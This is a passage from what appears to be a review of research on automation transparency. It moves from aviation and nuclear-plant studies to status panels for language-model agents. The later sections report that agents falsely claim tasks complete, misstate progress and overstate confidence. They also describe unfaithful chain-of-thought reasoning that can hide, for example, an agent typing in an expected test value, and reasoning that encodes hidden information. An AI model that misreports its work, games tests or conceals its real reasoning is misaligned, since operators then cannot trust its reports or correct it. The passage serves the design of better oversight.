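In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) reach a much more negative conclusion. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, they had 24 Army aviators do four computer tasks at once: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on target and balancing fuel tanks. Software estimated each aviator's workload. When the estimate rose too high, the software took over a task in some sessions (a forced handoff), and in others it suggested doing so and left the decision to the aviator (a voluntary one). In half the sessions of each kind, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching, and let the aviator adjust how the software made its decisions.

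They conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and recommend leaving such information off by default, but their averages mostly do not support this.

| Measure | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload rating during the task (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
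| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| SAGAT perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| SAGAT comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAGAT projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Neither workload rating differed significantly with the panel (p = 0.765 for the NASA-TLX and 0.563 for the rating during the task). Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly, and both were better with the panel. Vogl and colleagues had reversed the sign of these two scores so that a higher number would mean more workload, but then seem to have read the reversed numbers as if higher still meant better performance. The table above gives both scores with their original signs.

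Something similar appears to have happened with awareness. The summary reports better comprehension and projection in the sessions without a panel, but projection was far better with the panel. Vogl and colleagues separated the two conditions using a formula that gave projection a negative weight, so a high score on the formula went with poor projection, but their discussion treats a high score as a sign of good projection.

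The aviators' comprehension was lower with the panel, mainly when the software switched tasks by itself, and they looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks less often. The benefit of voluntary handoffs for comprehension is clearer, though one of the sample questions asked which tasks had recently been automated, and people who had chosen to automate them would remember this better.

The results for this panel were therefore mixed, with no sign that it increased the workload the aviators felt. The study provides little evidence on whether showing an aid's reasons for a recommendation helps, because the panel mostly described the software's estimate of the aviator and added controls as well as information. One sample projection question was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which does not quite test whether the aviator knew what the automation would do next.

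### Nuclear crews and ship navigators

Most experiments on transparency use students. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. Its first two experiments concerned small automatic devices, such as controllers and interlocks, whose activity is easy to overlook. The transparent version showed each device's activity beside the component it controlled, and added more detailed displays and spoken messages. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews responded faster, detected more abnormal readings and found the work less complex. Self-rated awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the messages gave the reason equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

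In the third experiment, automation carried out whole procedures, such as starting the plant from cold, and separate screens listed its past, current and upcoming actions. Awareness, workload and task success did not change, but crews became worse at noticing abnormal readings and checking information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to watch both the plant and the automation, and that the extra screens distracted them. The experiment changed both the kind of automation and where its information appeared, so it cannot show which change caused the problem. In case placement was the cause, a designer can put the harbor aid's reasons on the map, beside the aircraft they concern.

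For the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Van de Merwe tested 34 ship navigators supervising an automatic collision-avoidance system and found that transparency improved their awareness and task performance, but found no effect on workload. Tatasciore and colleagues count this among the studies of experts that generally favor transparency, but they urge care where decisions are urgent.

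### Information without advice

Nearly all the experiments on decision aids combine extra information with a recommendation, which makes it hard to know what each contributes. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separated them in another vehicle-selection task. Recommendations made people faster and more accurate overall, but worse at telling whether the information on the screen was correct. More information improved accuracy significantly only when a recommendation came with it. Withholding the recommendation made people examine the evidence more closely without improving their choices.

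In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), 88 participants could open a fuller display whenever they liked. Their hit rate was higher than with a fixed basic display and not significantly different from that with a fixed full one. They opened the fuller display on 43% of missions, though 21 participants never opened it and 12 opened it every time.

### Why the reviews disagree

Van de Merwe and colleagues narrowed 1,714 search results to 17 experiments from safety-critical fields. They report a general trend toward better awareness and performance without extra workload. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task, and only five measured awareness, workload and performance together. Statistical reporting was too uneven across the experiments for a pooled estimate, so they based their conclusion on which results went up, down or stayed level.

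A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens found that transparency improved accuracy and speed and made people rely more on automation. It covered 81 studies, according to Rajabiyazdi in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. The size of the accuracy benefit is less clear, because Pharmer and colleagues, including Wickens, call it large in one passage and small to medium in another.

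Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* began with 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, but was much stricter about which ones to combine. It compared displays with and without one additional type of information, and only ten experiments were similar enough to include. Rajabiyazdi reports that these ten do not justify concluding that transparency improves performance on average. This is weaker than finding no effect, since ten varied experiments could easily leave a real benefit uncertain. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that experiments without a benefit had gone unpublished. Such missing experiments could make any of these reviews too favorable.

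Much of the disagreement comes from the reviews' different definitions of transparency. Sargent and colleagues included raw data, confidence ratings and advance instructions about how an aid works. Many of the experiments in van de Merwe's review compared a sparse display with one that added several things at once, which makes a benefit more likely to appear than adding a single item does. The vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues would probably not qualify for Rajabiyazdi's comparison, because its full display added both the aid's reasoning and the projected effects of conditions on the route.

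Whether a reviewer counts that experiment as a success also depends on the measure of performance, since it would be a success by hit rate or d′ but show no effect by correct rejections. Rajabiyazdi's statistical model also assumes that the true effect differs from one system to another. If so, even a clearly positive average would leave the harbor designer unsure whether this particular display helps, and the designer would still have to test it with the harbor's own operators and many wrong recommendations.

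## Displays for AI that learns and for language-model agents

In most of these experiments the aid was simulated, so its display was accurate by design. Tatasciore and colleagues, for example, designed both their aid's mistakes and the graphs that revealed them. Nobody can guarantee that the display will be accurate for a system that has learned from data. The system may fail to detect that a task is beyond its abilities, an update may change its behavior, and the reasons it displays may not be the real reasons for its choice.

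Language-model agents have all of these problems. In such an agent, a language model chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or command line, reads the result, and repeats until it treats the task as finished. Much of what the operator sees is text the model wrote about itself.

### A status panel for a software agent

Suppose an agent is moving a company's billing software to a new payment library. The job takes about six hours, and an operator glances at a status panel between other tasks.

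| Field | On the panel | Source | How it can be wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current action | Running the billing tests | Execution log | The command ran but failed, or did something else | Show the result and the changed files |
| Goal | Switch libraries, leave every invoice unchanged | The operator's request, restated by the model | The restatement adds or drops a condition | Show the original request and the agent's assumptions |
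| Plan | Step 6 of 9 | The model's own account | An earlier step is unfinished | Tie each step to a test |
| Reason | Kept the old rounding code because two reports use it | The model's own account | Something else drove the choice | Look for the two reports, then rerun the step on a copy without them |
| Forecast | Done by 15:00 | The model's own account, or a measurement of past jobs | This job is unlike earlier ones | Compare past forecasts with finishing times |
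| Confidence | 85% | The model's own account | The figure is usually too high | Compare past figures with results |

The log is the most dependable source, but it can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asked an agent to order a pizza. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart held only two. A panel should therefore show the state of the cart, or of the billing code, as well as the agent's actions.

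Language-model agents can misreport their own progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) required agents in a simulated telecom help desk to end each reply with a tag for the stage they had reached. The researchers worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right tag at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Most of the wrong mid-task tags named a stage the agent had already passed, though some marked the task complete too early.

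In another test, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6% to 64%, although the task was no closer to completion. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), a coding agent declared success on 100% of its tasks, but manual checks confirmed 57%. On the billing panel, "Step 6 of 9" should mean that the tests for five steps have passed.

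### Checking the confidence figure

A designer can check an agent's confidence figure by comparing it with how often the agent succeeded. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 software repair tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. After an agent attempted each task, a second agent running the same model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct. The researchers also collected estimates before the work began, and from a reviewer told to look for bugs. The table shows averages, some calculated from the reported gaps between estimate and outcome.

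| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate on review | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every estimate was far too high. A designer can correct the average error by replacing the model's estimate with the actual success rate on earlier jobs that had similar estimates. If the billing agent estimated an 80% to 90% chance of success on each of 50 earlier jobs and 30 of them succeeded, the panel should show "about 60%, based on 50 jobs". With so few jobs, the true rate could easily be 14 points higher or lower.

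Confidence estimates help an operator pick out the bad jobs only if failed jobs tend to get lower estimates than successful ones, and correcting the average does not help with this. Given a random success and a random failure, the ordinary reviewers ranked the two correctly only 51% to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. An operator with time to inspect 20 of 100 jobs would do little better by choosing the 20 with the lowest confidence than by choosing 20 at random.

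A model's estimates of its own success may be more useful on short tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 small Python tasks. All the models overestimated their success, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so designers should repeat the test with the current model on the kind of work the operator does.

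### Whether the displayed reason is the real one

A displayed reason is faithful if it is the one that produced the system's behavior. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text may not be faithful, even though it seems a natural fit for the panel's "reason" field.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' chains of thought are faithful by planting hints in questions. If a model changes its answer to match a hint, the hint evidently influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The models usually left it out. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), they revealed the hint in 1% to 20% of cases. That paper also cites a 2026 test by Young, in which 12 models with downloadable weights scored between 40% and 90% for faithfulness. Training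 method predicted a model's score better than size did.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason at length. A factor missing from the reasoning shown on the panel may therefore still have affected what the agent did. For example, if the billing agent made a test pass by typing in the expected invoice total, its reasoning might describe an ordinary repair.

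The reasoning text may also be getting less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what the leading developers had published up to October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI's tests also suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios. Anthropic's tests still found unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind did not regularly report faithfulness.

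Davies and Bearman describe several ways a model's written reasoning can mislead. The model may reach an answer first and then write a justification, it may need to write text to compute the answer even though the words themselves mean little, or it may encode hidden information in its choice of words. Each problem requires a different test, so a good score on one faithfulness test does not rule out the others.

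Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, come to a more favorable conclusion by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. This is close to what an operator needs. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then changed one or two details. Five other models predicted the new answer, with and without the explanation of the first one. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

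(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of a possible 20 points. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

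In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, however, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve into the men.

The observers in this study were models, and the questions had two possible answers, so the result may not apply to people watching a six-hour job. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' self-explanations, partly because a model can change both its answer and its explanation when asked again. A designer who tests the "reason" field should therefore run each case several times.

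Operators can still use a displayed reason if they treat it as a claim to check. If an agent says it kept the old rounding code because two reports use it, operators can verify that the reports do. It is much harder to establish whether this was why the agent kept the code, but that often matters less.

### What people catch when they review an agent's work

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo through six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. Depending on their group, they could edit the agent's plan, approve or change each action, do both, or do neither. On the three tasks where the plan was flawed, people's trust matched the quality of the plan only 3% to 27% of the time.

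One request was for two currency trades. The plan put both in a single step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained. The task always failed when people could not edit the plan, and succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when they could. But editing lowered the average quality of good plans from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale.

Checking actions as they happened worked better in the travel task, where the agent often chose an itinerary that did not meet the request. Success rose from about 5% to about 23%. Both kinds of involvement raised some parts of the workload rating, and neither significantly improved how well trust matched results.

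Newer agents write better plans than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but people also had trouble with them in three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, an agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent had guessed the child's price, and only three people noticed.

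The second study compared ways to summarize a finished run. People recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they took longer with the list. The tasks differed between formats, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

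In the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record of the run and tested this display on work by a GPT-5 agent. People judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73% using the ordinary record. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer correct answers. With the new display, they found errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but were more confident when they missed one, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The green check marks beside each requirement may have contributed to this confidence, because they repeated the agent's own mistaken claims that it had met the requirements.

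Other interfaces have made agents easier to follow. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people found information about an agent's run faster with a purpose-built display. In *Morae* (2025), people using an agent that gave audio feedback after each step rated their awareness of its actions at 6.2, compared with 4.9 for OpenAI's Operator. Faster lookup and higher self-rated awareness may not help people catch more errors.

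People also need to know when to look. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight participants said that even when they could take over an agent's screen, they were unsure when to check it. The right time depends on how long a check takes and how much harm an error does if it is found late. Suppose step 2 of the billing job has a 10% chance of going wrong, and redoing the later steps would take four hours, so the expected delay is 24 minutes. If a two-minute check catches such an error about half the time, as in the third study above, it saves 12 minutes on average. Checking all nine steps would take 18 minutes, more than this one risk justifies. The panel should therefore prompt people to check after steps that later work depends on and before steps that are hard to undo.

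### Warnings the agent cannot give

Falling confidence is not always a useful trigger for the warnings that the National Academies committee wanted about limits a system cannot detect itself. Kaddour and colleagues collected confidence estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each task. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, but they fell by similar amounts on tasks that later succeeded and tasks that failed, so an alarm based on them would have interrupted both. The estimates for Gemini 3 Pro became somewhat informative from the halfway point.

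A reviewer told to find bugs gives better estimates of whether an agent's work is correct, though it cost about twice as much. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a repair that failed an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would drop the new data, and gave the repair a 25% chance. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, looking for bugs lowered the estimates more on failed tasks than on successful ones, although the study was too small to be sure. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered both equally, so lowering every estimate by a fixed amount could have had the same effect.

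Agreement between models is weak evidence that their prediction is correct. Before the work began, the three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but that prediction was right only 13% of the time.

The billing panel can also use measurements that don't depend on any model's judgment. It could alert the operator when the agent repeats a failing command, edits files outside the billing code, or goes much longer than usual without passing another test. A designer would have to set the thresholds from past jobs and count the false alarms. These alerts will still miss a job that runs smoothly toward the wrong result, so some finished work needs checking even without an alert.

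### Telling operators what has changed

In Objective 5-7, the National Academies committee asks for ways to convey quickly how and when a system's behavior and reasoning have changed, perhaps relative to the operator's existing understanding. It notes that suppliers can update even conventional automation remotely with little notice. A language model's displayed name may stay the same after an update. Wang and colleagues note that one model name in their study, deepseek-v4-flash, was a rolling alias, which the supplier can point to a newer version.

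Their results also show why operators need to know how reliable each model's tags are. With GPT-5.5, the tag for a finished task was usually right, but the mid-task tags were usually wrong. With GPT-6 Astra, after the researchers removed formatting that their software could not read, every mid-task tag was right, but only 48% of finished tasks had the correct tag. An operator who had learned when to trust the older model's tags would have misjudged the newer model's, even though the panel looked the same.

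A useful notice would describe the change in terms of the operator's work, for example "New model since Monday. It now often marks finished jobs as unfinished." A version number alone would not have helped. To write such a notice, the designer needs to rerun a set of past jobs on each new version and compare the results job by job, because an average can conceal new failures. If successes rise from 70 to 75 out of 100, the new version may have fixed 15 jobs and broken 10, and the operator needs to know about those 10. The designer should also recalculate the confidence figures, since the old ones were based on a different model's record.

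Some systems change gradually as they learn, without a release to mark the change. For example, the harbor aid began choosing aircraft B on wet nights. Its designer could compare recent choices in the log with earlier ones and show "B chosen on 14 of the last 16 wet nights, previously 5 of 16". The operator would then know that the aid's behavior had changed, even if nobody could yet explain why.
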